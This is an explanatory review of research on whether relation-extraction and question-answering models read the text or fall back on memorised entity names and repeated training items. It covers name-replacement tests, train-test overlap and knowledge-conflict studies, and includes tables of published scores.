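In *Learning from Context or Names?*, Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020) ran partial-input tests on TACRED, a benchmark of 106,264 examples with 42 possible labels. One label, *no relation*, covers 79.5 per cent of the examples. The researchers trained and tested three models, CNN, BERT and MTB, on five versions of the data. CNN is an older kind of network, and MTB ("matching the blanks") is a version of BERT with extra pretraining on sentences that mention the same pair of entities.

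| F1 on TACRED | CNN | BERT | MTB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence and names | 0.547 | 0.683 | 0.691 |
| Sentence with types in place of names | 0.591 | 0.686 | 0.696 |
| Sentence with names hidden | 0.441 | 0.570 | 0.581 |
| Names alone | 0.434 | 0.466 | 0.433 |
| Types alone | 0.295 | 0.277 | 0.304 |

Given only the names, BERT reached about two thirds of its full score. Given the sentence with the names hidden, it scored 11 points below its full score, but adding only the type of each name, such as person or date, recovered the whole loss. So when BERT has the sentence, most of what it gains from the names is their type.

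Entity types are legitimate evidence for a relation, since *born in* can hold between a person and a place but not between two companies. A model that relies on types should also pass a test that replaces names with others of the same type. Types become a shortcut only if the model predicts a relation from them regardless of whether the sentence expresses it.

Names contain more information than types, since names alone scored 19 points higher than types alone. Some of this extra information must be memorised pairs, and some could be clues in the names themselves, such as a surname shared by two relatives. On average it didn't help BERT once the model also had the sentence, perhaps because it helped in some cases and misled in others. Peng and colleagues found examples of both. Given names and a sentence saying that a woman "was born in Washington state", BERT predicted that she lived there,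 because in the training data *Washington* occurred only with that relation. Given types instead of names, BERT failed to identify *Ruben* and *Ruben van Assouw* as the same boy. CNN did better with types than with names, as one would expect if it had overfitted to particular names.

Peng and colleagues also examined a sample of the examples that BERT got wrong only when blanks replaced the names. In 31 per cent, the rest of the sentence didn't express the relation. A phrase about the leader of "the Baptist group", for instance, no longer indicates her religion once *Baptist* is hidden. Another 27 per cent became ambiguous, as when a blank could be a country or a state. In the remaining 42 per cent, the sentence stated the relation clearly and the model still missed it. The researchers suspect that the model with names had relied on superficial cues to get these right. That is possible, but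 the names could also have helped by revealing entity types, because a sentence is easier to parse when you know which blank is a person.

How much the names reveal depends on the benchmark. *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, tested BERT on Wiki80, a dataset with 80 relations. BERT chose the right relation 76.3 per cent of the time when given only the names and 73.4 per cent when given only the rest of the sentence. A random guess would be right about 1 per cent of the time. In the later tests by Peng and colleagues on the same dataset, accuracy was slightly higher with the rest of the sentence (81.0 per cent) than with the names (78.1 per cent), so which gives better results depends on details of the model.

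Some datasets reward name recognition because of how they are labelled. To avoid paying annotators, their makers take pairs of entities from a database of facts and give every sentence that mentions a pair the relation recorded there. "Bill Gates retired from Microsoft" then gets the label *founder*. The label depends only on the names, so a model that ignores the rest of the sentence is following the rule that produced the labels. Han and colleagues built such a dataset, Wiki-Distant, and found that a model given only the names did better on it than one given the sentences without the names (0.173 against 0.145, measured by area under the precision-recall curve). On a similar, older dataset, the model given the sentences without the names did better (0.216 against 0.185).

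### Pretraining with most names blanked out

Peng and colleagues wanted a model that would keep the type information but rely less on particular names. They added a pretraining stage between BERT's general pretraining and its fine-tuning. For this stage they collected 867,278 Wikipedia sentences that mention two entities with a known relation in Wikidata, a public database of facts.

Two sentences count as neighbours if the database records the same relation for both pairs. "SpaceX was founded in 2002 by Elon Musk" is a neighbour of a sentence that calls Bill Gates the co-founder of Microsoft. The model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, a vector, and learns to pick out the neighbour of a given sentence from among *N* sentences about other relations. The quantity it minimises is

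L = −log [ e^(a·b) / ( e^(a·b) + Σᵢ e^(a·bᵢ) ) ]

where *a* is the vector of the given sentence, *b* that of its neighbour, and *b*₁ to *b*_N those of the others. The product *a·b* is large when two vectors point the same way, so training pulls sentences about the same relation together and pushes the rest apart. The researchers also blank out each name with a probability of 0.7. The names that remain visible are there so that the model can still learn what type of thing a name stands for. Memorising a pair is of little use, because neighbours usually mention different entities. MTB is more exposed to that problem, since its matching sentences share the same two entities and any name left visible helps to match them.

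The labels in this stage are noisy because a sentence about a press conference can mention Musk and SpaceX without stating that he founded the company. The researchers accept this noise because fine-tuning will follow.

| F1 on TACRED, by share of training data used | 1% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentence and names | 0.211 | 0.579 | 0.683 |
| New method, sentence and names | 0.485 | 0.633 | 0.695 |
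| BERT, names hidden | 0.167 | 0.446 | 0.570 |
| New method, names hidden | 0.393 | 0.515 | 0.593 |
| BERT, names alone | 0.220 | 0.433 | 0.466 |
| New method, names alone | 0.350 | 0.453 | 0.450 |

The gain was large with 1 per cent of the training data, about 680 examples, and small with all of it. With so few examples, plain BERT did no better with the whole sentence than with the names alone. The new method made much better use of the sentence, but it also raised the score on names alone by 13 points, which the researchers attributed to better recognition of entity types. None of these scores comes from sentences with replaced names, so they don't show whether the model memorises less.

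### The right event and the wrong people

A model can use entity types and still not read the sentence properly. "Ed was born in 1561, the son of John, a carpenter, and his wife Mary" gives a birth year only for Ed. A model that checks only whether the sentence mentions a birth, a person and a year will also assign 1561 as the birth year of John and Mary.

In *Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data*, Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) trace this habit to how TACRED was built. Annotators labelled only some of the pairs in each sentence, and the selection favoured pairs likely to be related. An example labelled *no relation* therefore usually comes from a sentence that describes no relevant relation. Only 3.46 per cent of the sentences contain pairs with different labels, so a model is rarely penalised for attaching the right event to the wrong people.

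Entity types alone can mislead a model when they fit only one relation. TACRED, for example, has only one relation between a person and a religion. The researchers ran a trained model on 21,284 Wikipedia sentences that mention one of each. In 38 per cent of them, it predicted that the person followed the religion. The researchers checked 100 of those predictions and found 42 wrong.

To test the combined habit, they built a challenge set, CRE, from real Wikipedia sentences. They looked for sentences in which a model based on SpanBERT, a variant of BERT, had assigned the same relation to two different pairs, since at least one of the answers was probably wrong. Two of the researchers then labelled the pairs by hand. CRE has 3,000 sentences and 10,844 pairs, and a model being tested has to decide whether a given relation holds for each pair.

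| Accuracy on CRE (%) | Relation holds | Relation does not hold | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT, trained on TACRED | 89.7 | 42.5 | 63.5 |
| BERT, trained on TACRED | 70.0 | 64.8 | 67.1 |
| RoBERTa, trained on TACRED | 82.9 | 65.3 | 73.1 |
| SpanBERT, trained on question answering | 71.5 | 78.7 | 75.5 |
| BERT, trained on question answering | 62.9 | 70.9 | 67.4 |

SpanBERT's 42.5 per cent is partly due to the researchers choosing sentences it had got wrong. The other models trained on TACRED also did worse when the relation didn't hold, although the sentences hadn't been chosen for those models' mistakes.

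The last two models were trained on question answering instead. For a claim that Mark founded FB, the researchers asked "Who founded FB?" and "What did Mark found?", and accepted the claim if either answer was right. These models did much worse on TACRED itself, with F1 scores of 59.1 and 52.0 compared with 70.8 and 67.5 for their counterparts. On CRE, SpanBERT's overall score rose by 12 points. BERT's barely rose, and the model mainly accepted fewer claims, so the evidence that training on question answering improves reading is mixed.

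Adding half of CRE to the training data raised SpanBERT's accuracy from 41.6 to 83.4 per cent on pairs in the other half for which the relation didn't hold. Accuracy on pairs for which it did hold fell by only about 4 points, and the TACRED score hardly changed. The model could evidently learn to check which pair a relation applied to, but its original training data had rarely required it to. Replacing names would not reveal that a model skips this check, because a model that gives John the wrong birth year will do the same for anyone in his place.

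### Repeating facts from the training set

The models so far were given the two entities already marked. An end-to-end system must find both the entities and the relation, which gives it another opportunity to rely on memory. *Separating Retention from Extraction in the Evaluation of End-to-end Relation Extraction* measured this with a lookup baseline called the retention heuristic. It finds pairs of mentions in a test sentence that were related in the training data and gives each pair its most common training label.

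On CoNLL04, a benchmark made up mainly of proper names, 23 per cent of the test relations repeat a training triple exactly. In another 34 per cent, one of the two entities appeared in training in the same role and with the same relation. These are the F1 scores, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Exact repeats | One entity repeated | New | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup baseline | 90.9 | | | 35.5 |
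| SpERT without words between the entities | 92.3 | 60.8 | 54.2 | 64.7 |
| SpERT | 91.4 | 66.9 | 58.5 | 69.0 |
| TABTO | 92.6 | 72.1 | 64.7 | 73.8 |
| PURE | 89.9 | 66.6 | 58.5 | 68.2 |

On exact repeats, three neural systems built on BERT did about as well as a program that can't read. The second row is a version of SpERT without its separate summary of the words between the two entities. Removing that summary lowered the score on new relations by 4 points and on partial repeats by 6, but did no harm on exact repeats. (This version could still pick up some context through BERT.)

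The benefit of lookup varies with the data. In ACE2005, the share of exact repeats is also 23 per cent, but the baseline scored only 34.3 on them, because many mentions are words such as *it* that can refer to anything. In SciERC, a collection of scientific text, the test set has just five exact repeats.

Sentences with repeated facts may be easier to read, so the researchers also swapped the two entities. One original sentence states that John Wilkes Booth "assassinated President Lincoln", and the triple (John Wilkes Booth, Kill, President Lincoln) is in the training set. The altered version reads "President Lincoln, who assassinated John Wilkes Booth, was an actor." A system that reads the sentence should return (President Lincoln, Kill, John Wilkes Booth), while one that relies on memory will return the training triple, which the sentence no longer supports.

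They did this for the only two suitable relations in CoNLL04, using sentences with exactly one relation of that type. In the table, "stated" is the F1 score for the relation that the altered sentence expresses, and "old" is the F1 score for the original relation, which should be zero.

| | *Kill*, original text | *Kill*, swapped: stated | *Kill*, swapped: old | *Located in*, swapped: stated | *Located in*, swapped: old |
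|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpERT | 86.2 | 35.0 | 57.8 | 24.9 | 33.5 |
| TABTO | 89.6 | 27.6 | 59.5 | 36.1 | 34.9 |
| PURE | 84.1 | 52.3 | 14.3 | 59.3 | 5.1 |

After the swap, SpERT and TABTO returned the original *Kill* relation more often than the one the sentence now stated. They still found the names as well as before, so the errors weren't just a general drop in performance. PURE was the weakest of the three on the original *Kill* sentences but by far the best on the altered ones.

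The researchers attribute the difference to entity types. PURE uses one network to find the entities and a second to classify the relation between them, with markers around each entity that can include its type. SpERT and TABTO use the same representation of each entity for both tasks, and that representation depends heavily on the entity's words. For *Kill*, both entities are people, so their types don't show the direction of the relation, and the classifier has to work out from the sentence who killed whom.

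This explanation is plausible, but the systems differ in other ways too, and the experiment didn't vary the use of entity types on its own. The swapped sentences are also false, and BERT may have learned in pretraining that Booth killed Lincoln. That knowledge could explain some of the other two systems' errors, but it can't easily explain why PURE does better, because all three systems start from BERT. For *located in*, the first entity is usually a city and the second a country, so the swapped text also places a country inside a city, and a reader might reasonably suspect a mistake.

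### How far do scores fall with new names?

Name replacement avoids most of these false statements about famous people, and it can cover a whole benchmark. TACRED badly needs such a test because its subject names repeat so often. In *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023) counted only 420 different subject names in TACRED's 15,509 test examples. One of them, the company ShopperTrak, is the subject of 270 examples.

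They also report that the names provide a shortcut in more than 70 per cent of the examples, meaning that a model called LUKE gave the correct answer from the names alone. That figure may be less striking than it looks, because about four fifths of TACRED's examples have no relation. If the count includes them, a model that answers *no relation* whenever it is given no sentence would also be right more than 70 per cent of the time.

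Their replacement procedure, ENTRE, swaps each name for another of the same type from a list of 902,007 people and 24,933 organisations, mostly from Wikipedia. The researchers removed examples with wrongly marked entities and released the remaining 12,419 altered examples as a benchmark called ENTRED. LUKE's F1 score fell from 72.7 on TACRED to 45.0 with the new names, a relative drop of 38 per cent, although the paper's table gives 44. The score of a second model, IRE, fell from 74.6 to 49.3.

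These numbers are closer to a worst case than to the average effect of one new name, because ENTRE searches for names that cause an error. It replaces the names in each example, then replaces them again wherever the model is still right, up to 200 times. Suppose a model is right about a certain sentence with 99 per cent of all possible names. It has a 99 per cent chance of being right after one random replacement, but only about a 13 per cent chance (0.99^200) of being right after every one of 200 independent replacements. If a model is still right about a sentence after all 200 rounds, the names can hardly affect its answer there.

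Later results support this reading. In *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction* (2025), Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues followed this group's approach to make their own test sets, using names from Wikipedia that don't appear in the training set. In *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models* (2023), Wang, Mo and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on ENTRED.

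| F1 | TACRED | New names | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUKE, original ENTRE study | 72.7 | 45.0 | 38% |
| IRE, original ENTRE study | 74.6 | 49.3 | 34% |
| LUKE, 2025 study | 71.1 | 63.8 | 10% |
| RoBERTa, types not given | 71.1 | 62.3 | 12% |
| RoBERTa, types given | 74.6 | 68.9 | 8% |

RoBERTa with marked types, in the last row, follows the same earlier paper as IRE and has the same score on TACRED, but it lost 6 points where IRE lost 25. The most likely reason is that the names in the second test were not chosen to defeat the model being tested. A relative loss of around 10 per cent is the better estimate for an ordinary new name in a single sentence. Giving the model the types reduced the loss, as one would expect if types are the useful part of a name.

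Mensah and colleagues also tested LUKE on financial reports, where its score fell only from 75.0 to 73.4, and on biomedical text, where it fell from 56.9 to 51.8. Many of the financial relations connect a person with a job title or a company with a founding date, so the entity types already rule out most other relations.

Whole documents are harder. Meng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Document-Level Relation Extraction Models to Entity Name Variations*, replaced over 92 per cent of the entities in a set of Wikipedia passages with others of a closely matching type, such as one boy band with another. They gave each alias its own replacement, so *Sony Music* and *Sony* became *Matador Records* and *Matador*. They made five random versions of each passage and didn't search for names that caused errors. The best model's score still fell from 79.3 to 57.0.

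Nearly all of this loss came from missed relations. For one BERT-based model, recall dropped from 65.5 to 37.3 per cent, while precision dropped only from 84.6 to 81.5. The loss was also larger when the two entities never appeared in the same sentence. The model then has to combine several statements, and already knowing the entities helps most.

The renamed text may no longer have supported some of the missing relations. If annotators marked a city as belonging to a country because they already knew it did, replacing both names removes the basis for that label. But this can't explain the whole loss. When Meng and colleagues trained the best model on renamed passages as well as the originals, using a separate set of names, it scored 68.9 on the renamed test. The renamed passages therefore contained enough information to recover at least 12 of the 22 lost points.

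### Large language models

Meng and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the same passages, with three solved examples. Its score fell from 32.4 to 23.1 when the entities were replaced, a relative loss of 29 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for the best fine-tuned model. GPT-4 Turbo was not fine-tuned on the benchmark's 3,053 training passages, so memorised training labels can't explain much of its loss. Information about the original entities from pretraining may explain more, since the replacements were far more obscure. The median entity appeared in 81 Wikidata facts before the change and 13 after it. This may also explain much of the fine-tuned models' loss. But GPT-4 Turbo's scores were low throughout, and the researchers tested it on only a fifth of the passages.

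Knowledge from pretraining can override the plain meaning of a sentence. *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models* gives an example in which GPT-3.5 labelled the relation in "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" as *founder* when the options were *founder* and *visitor*. Replacing names with unexplained placeholders stopped GPT-3.5 from repeating remembered relations altogether, but its F1 score was only 37.9. The score was 71.8 when the prompt described each placeholder by listing a few similar entities. Large models, like BERT, evidently need information about what kind of thing a name stands for.

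Tests of newer models on relation extraction with replaced names seem to be rare. Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, compared a fine-tuned model of half a billion parameters with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were given no solved examples. On general text, the small model averaged an F1 of 0.83 and the large ones 0.69 and 0.66. The researchers attribute the small model's lead to training on the task. A model learns the annotators' conventions from that training, but it can also learn the names that recur in the test sets, and these averages don't separate the two effects.

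Related tasks better show how newer models treat names. *MemoReason* (2026) used 400 document-based questions whose answers stay the same when the names change. Invented names lowered the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, from 58.3 to 54.5 per cent. Two other models, including a larger one, showed no significant loss when only the names changed.

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, came closer to relation extraction by asking models for a person's occupation, age, country and gender according to a short text. They wrote texts about ordinary people and gave them either the names of 995 public figures or similar invented names. The prompt told the models to use only what the text stated or clearly implied. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna recognised between 93 and 99 per cent of the famous names. When a text contradicted what they remembered,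 for example by making a film star a plumber in Winnipeg, none of them ever gave the remembered answer. This differs markedly from GPT-3.5's answer in the Microsoft building example, though the instructions here were also stricter.

The models differed when the text gave no answer, as in a sentence stating only that someone had joined a choir. The correct response was to say that the answer wasn't given. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the famous person's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often when the sentence used that person's name than when it used an invented one, and the person's age group 14.9 points more often. It did this more when offered a bonus for specific answers. Checking its answers against an encyclopedia would not expose the problem, because 98.6 per cent of these unsupported answers were true of the famous person.

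## Do question-answering systems find answers or recall them from training?

Many test questions repeat questions from the training data, so a system can answer them from memory. That isn't a fault in itself, but a benchmark score is useful only if it predicts how the system will handle new questions.

### Repeated questions and answers

Lewis and colleagues measured how often test questions and answers in three open-domain benchmarks repeat those in the training data. Natural Questions uses real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia, TriviaQA uses questions from trivia websites, and WebQuestions is a smaller set of search-engine questions. A program could find the repeated answers, but spotting repeated questions took human judgement, so three expert annotators went through 1,000 test questions from each benchmark. For each, they looked at up to 50 training questions with similar answers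 and marked any paraphrase that had the same answer. When two people annotated the same 100 questions, they agreed on 93 per cent.

| | Test questions | Answer seen in training | Question repeated from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 63.6% | 32.5% |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 71.7% | 33.6% |
| WebQuestions | 2,032 | 57.9% | 27.5% |

The researchers then separated three abilities: recalling the answer to a question repeated from training, answering a new question whose answer appears in training, and answering a new question whose answer does not. The table shows how often five systems gave exactly the right answer on Natural Questions. FiD (Fusion-in-Decoder) and DPR (Dense Passage Retrieval) are open-book systems, which search Wikipedia. T5-11B and BART are closed-book models, which use only their parameters. The last row is a lookup baseline that finds the most similar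 training question and repeats its answer.

| Exact match (%) | All questions | Repeated question | New question, seen answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Lookup baseline | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The lookup matched BART overall, although it can never give a new answer. BART hardly ever gave a correct new answer either. T5-11B, with 11 billion parameters, did best on repeated questions but got fewer than one in ten questions with new answers right.

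Each system's total is again a weighted sum of its scores on the groups. In Natural Questions, 32.5 per cent of the questions are repeats, another 31.1 per cent (63.6 − 32.5) have only a seen answer, and the remaining 36.4 per cent have a new answer:

FiD: 0.325 × 71.3 + 0.311 × 48.3 + 0.364 × 34.5 = 23.2 + 15.0 + 12.6 = 50.8

BART: 0.325 × 67.6 + 0.311 × 10.2 + 0.364 × 0.8 = 22.0 + 3.2 + 0.3 ≈ 25.4

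Repeated questions account for about 46 per cent of FiD's score and about 86 per cent of BART's. The shares come from a sample of 1,000 questions, so the sums only approximate the published totals of 51.4 for FiD and 26.5 for BART.

FiD might have found many of those answers in Wikipedia anyway, so memory may account for less than 46 per cent of its score. If it had done only as well on the repeated questions as on new questions with seen answers, it would have lost 0.325 × (71.3 − 48.3), or about 7.5 points. BART would have lost 18.7 points, most of its score.

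The calculation assumes that the two groups are equally hard, but people tend to repeat questions about popular subjects, which Wikipedia covers well.

### New combinations are harder than new names

In *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021) examined what makes a new question difficult. They broke each question into its question word, verb, entities and remaining phrases. They classed a test question as a new combination if all its parts occurred in training but never together, and as having a new entity if it named something that no training question mentioned. Four annotators checked the grouping.

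| Exact match on Natural Questions (%) | Repeated question | New combination | New entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 78.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| DPR | 71.3 | 25.9 | 33.8 |
| T5-11B | 81.5 | 17.5 | 12.6 |
| BART | 76.3 | 5.9 | 3.4 |

The closed-book models did worst on new entities, as expected if they rely on memorised information. More than half of T5-11B's answers to these questions were answers from the training set. The open-book systems did better on new entities than on new combinations of familiar parts.

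Liu and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar names were themselves a problem. They took 100 questions with a new entity and replaced it, in both the question and the retrieved passages, with one from the training questions. FiD gave the same answer 73 per cent of the time, and some of the changed answers were due to faulty replacements. An unfamiliar name in the question evidently does little harm when the relevant text is available.

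Whether the systems struggle to combine familiar parts is less clear. On questions that combined familiar parts in new ways, accuracy was lower when the entity was common in training, and many of the most common entities were countries. When asked how many farmers there are in the USA, FiD answered 2.2 million instead of 3.2 million. A passage from the right article gave 2.2 million as the number of farms. Wikipedia has a lot of text about the United States, so a search returns many plausible wrong numbers. Questions about the country are also often ambiguous, for example because they don't specify a year.

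### Paragraph-length answers

Overlap is even greater in ELI5, a collection of questions and paragraph-length answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". For *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) had people compare each of 300 held-out questions with the seven most similar training questions. At least 81 per cent had a paraphrase in the training set, and all had a training question on a similar topic. The filter used to remove repeats from ELI5 compared words and missed many paraphrases.

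The researchers' own system, which led the public ranking for ELI5, searched Wikipedia before writing an answer. The researchers tested what the search contributed by replacing the retrieved paragraphs with random ones. The system's score on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of an answer's word sequence also occurs in a reference answer, fell only from 24.4 to 24.2. Human judges preferred the answers written with the retrieved paragraphs 40 per cent of the time and those written with random ones 33 per cent, and called the rest a tie.

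Krishna and colleagues think the repeated questions are one reason the system could do without its documents. They may be right, but ROUGE-L is too crude a measure to show it. Copying the question five times scored 20.0, which beat two earlier systems that searched Wikipedia. The new system also outscored the longest human answer, although judges preferred the human answer by 68 per cent to 14.

A follow-up, *New Methods & Metrics for LFQA tasks* (2021), used automatic comparisons to confirm the overlap but found less of it. The method may explain the difference, since an automatic detector that Krishna and colleagues tried also found paraphrases for only 43.6 per cent of the questions. The follow-up reports much less overlap in a newer version of ELI5.

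### Answering without reading the question

In reading comprehension, the passage supplied with the question contains the answer, so a model need not remember it. The model can still choose the right words without understanding the question or the passage. In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) fine-tuned BERT separately on five datasets and then altered the test questions or passages. The datasets were SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia paragraphs), QuAC (questions from conversations), NewsQA (questions about news articles), TriviaQA, and a version of Natural Questions with the passage supplied. F1 here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

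| F1 | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered test | 75.6 | 58.7 | 73.5 | 33.3 | 60.1 |
| Sentences of the passage shuffled | 70.5 | 38.7 | 64.5 | 32.4 | 48.2 |
| Only the first word of the question | 22.8 | 31.8 | 50.3 | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| No question at all | 49.5 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 20.2 | 13.4 |
| Simple rule instead of a model | 30.0 | 25.2 | 35.9 | 17.2 | 11.3 |

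When the question was cut to a single word such as *who* or *when*, the model for Natural Questions kept 68 per cent of its score. The simple rule in the last row helps to explain why. It returns the first person in the passage for *who*, the first date for *when* and so on, and scored 35.9. The SQuAD model's score of 49.5 without a question is less impressive than it looks, because the model did better on unanswerable questions when it couldn't see them. All five datasets include such questions, and the correct response is to give no answer.

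The shuffling test is weaker evidence of shortcuts, because a careful reader could also answer many of these questions from one sentence. Sen and Saffari also replaced the correct answers in 90 per cent of the answerable training examples with random strings from the passage. The SQuAD model still scored 32.1 on answerable questions, compared with 78.5 normally, and they conclude that some test questions must be trivial. But the remaining 10 per cent is still thousands of correct examples, and random errors don't teach a consistent wrong rule, so the model may have learned a real skill from the correct examples.

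The researchers also tested negation by turning questions such as "Who was the Norse leader" into "Who wasn't the Norse leader". Four of the five models mostly kept giving the original answer. The model trained on SQuAD almost never did, but it may not have understood the negation. In SQuAD's training data, 85 per cent of questions containing *n't* were unanswerable, so the model could pass this test by treating *n't* as a sign to give no answer.

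### Why models learn to match words first

Gradient descent tends to find easy rules early. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* with matched pairs of reading questions. They reworded questions from SQuAD by translating them into German, then Chinese and back into English. In the hard version, the passage named several possible answers, such as two people for a *who* question, and a model had to recognise a paraphrase to choose between them. In the easy version, the researchers deleted the sentences with the competing answers, so the question word was enough to find the answer. In a second dataset, the shortcut was a sentence that shared most of its words with the question.

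BERT learned the easy versions of the questions faster, reaching an F1 of 90 on its training set after 250 steps, compared with 350 for the hard versions. It also needed less capacity to learn them. When the researchers blocked part of its final layer, BERT needed 96 of the layer's units to reach an F1 of about 91 with the easy versions and 384 with the hard ones.

When the training data included both easy and hard questions, scores on the easy test questions rose quickly at first, well ahead of scores on the hard ones. The gap later stopped growing or narrowed if only 10 per cent of the training questions were easy, but stayed wide if 90 per cent were. BiDAF, an older network, scored 69 on the hard test after training only on hard questions, and 55 when 90 per cent of its training questions were easy.

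The drop fits the idea that once a model learns a shortcut, training no longer pushes it to learn anything else. But when 90 per cent of the questions were easy, the training set also had only about 630 hard ones instead of 6,306. Training a model on those 630 alone would show how much of the drop comes from having fewer hard examples. Lai and colleagues don't report that comparison, but their finding that models learn easy questions faster doesn't depend on it.

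### New names in the passage

A model could also choose a name in the passage because it already associates that name with the answer. Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, replaced the name in the answer throughout the passage and question. They used three kinds of replacement: names that answer other questions in the same test, real names from databases, and random letters. These are BERT's results:

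| Exact match (%) | Original name | Name from the same test | Database name | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81.2 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 76.9 |
| Natural Questions | 64.4 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| HotpotQA | 60.0 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 49.5 |
| SearchQA | 69.5 | 53.6 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
| TriviaQA | 73.4 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 25.4 |

BERT's performance dropped little on the first three datasets, where people had marked the answers in the passage. SearchQA and TriviaQA instead pair each question with web text that contains the answer string, whether or not the text supports the answer. Using memorised information about names can therefore help a model fit this training data.

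The different replacements help separate two causes. When a name is replaced with another from the same test, knowing about the original entity no longer helps, but the new name is still a typical answer for that dataset. This lowered BERT's scores by about 15 points on SearchQA and TriviaQA. Using names from a database, most of which were new to the model, lowered them by another 3 to 9 points. SpanBERT, whose pretraining hides whole phrases, did much better on unusual names than the similar model RoBERTa, but its scores fell about as much as RoBERTa's when the new names came from the same test.

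Some of the loss on those two datasets comes from questions that no reader could answer after the renaming. If the passage never said that Jack Higgins was the author, the original question could only be answered from prior knowledge of him, which doesn't help once his name is replaced. Renaming places caused the largest drops, from 76.4 to 40.1 on TriviaQA with database names. Yan and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data contain fewer different places than people. Renaming a country can also leave the names of its cities and neighbours unchanged in the passage, which might confuse any reader.

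Results conflict on whether larger models handle renamed entities better. Yan and colleagues found that larger models lost about as much performance as smaller ones on TriviaQA. Siro and Ajayi put African names into SQuAD in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models to Low Resource Entity Renaming* (2023). They found that larger models coped well and that names of people were particularly difficult. The two studies used different data and names, so neither result is safe to generalise.

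### When the passage contradicts memory

Renaming an entity everywhere avoids a direct clash with what the model learned in training. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created such clashes deliberately in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. For the question of whom the US fought in World War I, they changed the passage to say that the US declared war on Taiwan. A model that relies on the passage should answer *Taiwan*, while one that relies on memory will answer *Germany*.

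They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and calculated a memorisation ratio:

M = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which the model still gives the original answer, and *p*ₛ is the share in which it gives the substitute. If a model gives the original answer 20 per cent of the time, the substitute 48 per cent and something else 32 per cent, the ratio is 20/(20 + 48), or 29 per cent.

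For a T5 model fine-tuned on Natural Questions, the ratio was 29.5 per cent on its own training questions, 27.1 per cent on test questions whose answers appeared in the fine-tuning data, and 1.5 per cent on test questions whose answers did not. Much of what the model remembered must therefore have come from fine-tuning, though answers missing from the fine-tuning data are probably also rarer in pretraining text. Larger models relied more on memory. On questions with answers seen in fine-tuning, the ratio rose from under 15 per cent at 60 million parameters to at least 50 per cent at 11 billion.

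Developers usually train these systems on passages that a search program finds, and many of those don't contain the answer. The less often the training passages contained the answer, the more the model later ignored the passage it was given. This resembles what happened with SearchQA and TriviaQA, because a model that often gets useless text in training has to find the answer some other way. When Longpre and colleagues added passages with substituted answers to the training data, the ratio on test questions with seen answers fell from 27.1 to 1.9 per cent, so the model could use the passage.

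Recent models usually answer from the text they are given rather than from training, even when the text is wrong. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models 450 factual questions, each preceded by a sentence stating a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the wrong answer 99.1 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 per cent. The figures for Claude and GPT-5.5 fell to 85.1 and 84.0 per cent when the models had first given their own answers.

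Following the text this closely doesn't prove that a model reads well, because it could find the answer by matching words. For example, the added sentence "The director of *Supercock* is David Nutter" came before a question about who directed that film. The instructions also had a large effect. Models almost always followed the added sentence when told to use only the document, but when told to use their own knowledge, they followed it between 6 and 71 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

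All five models were more likely to keep an answer they had committed to if its subject was popular on Wikipedia. Llama 4 Maverick accepted the wrong sentence 84.6 per cent of the time for the least popular subjects and 53.8 per cent for the most popular. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a fact's tendency to change over time or be disputed predicted resistance better than popularity did. Models resisted more on these facts, even though a newer document is most useful for them. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect from how often people had edited a subject's database entry, but his questions were mainly about stable facts such as who directed a film.

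The measured effect of a conflict between the input and a model's training can also depend on which model judges the output. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) asked models to turn true and false data into text. With Kimi K3 as the judge, false data lowered ratings by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, but with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview the effect was three to four times as large. The researchers trusted Kimi K3 more because it agreed better with human raters.

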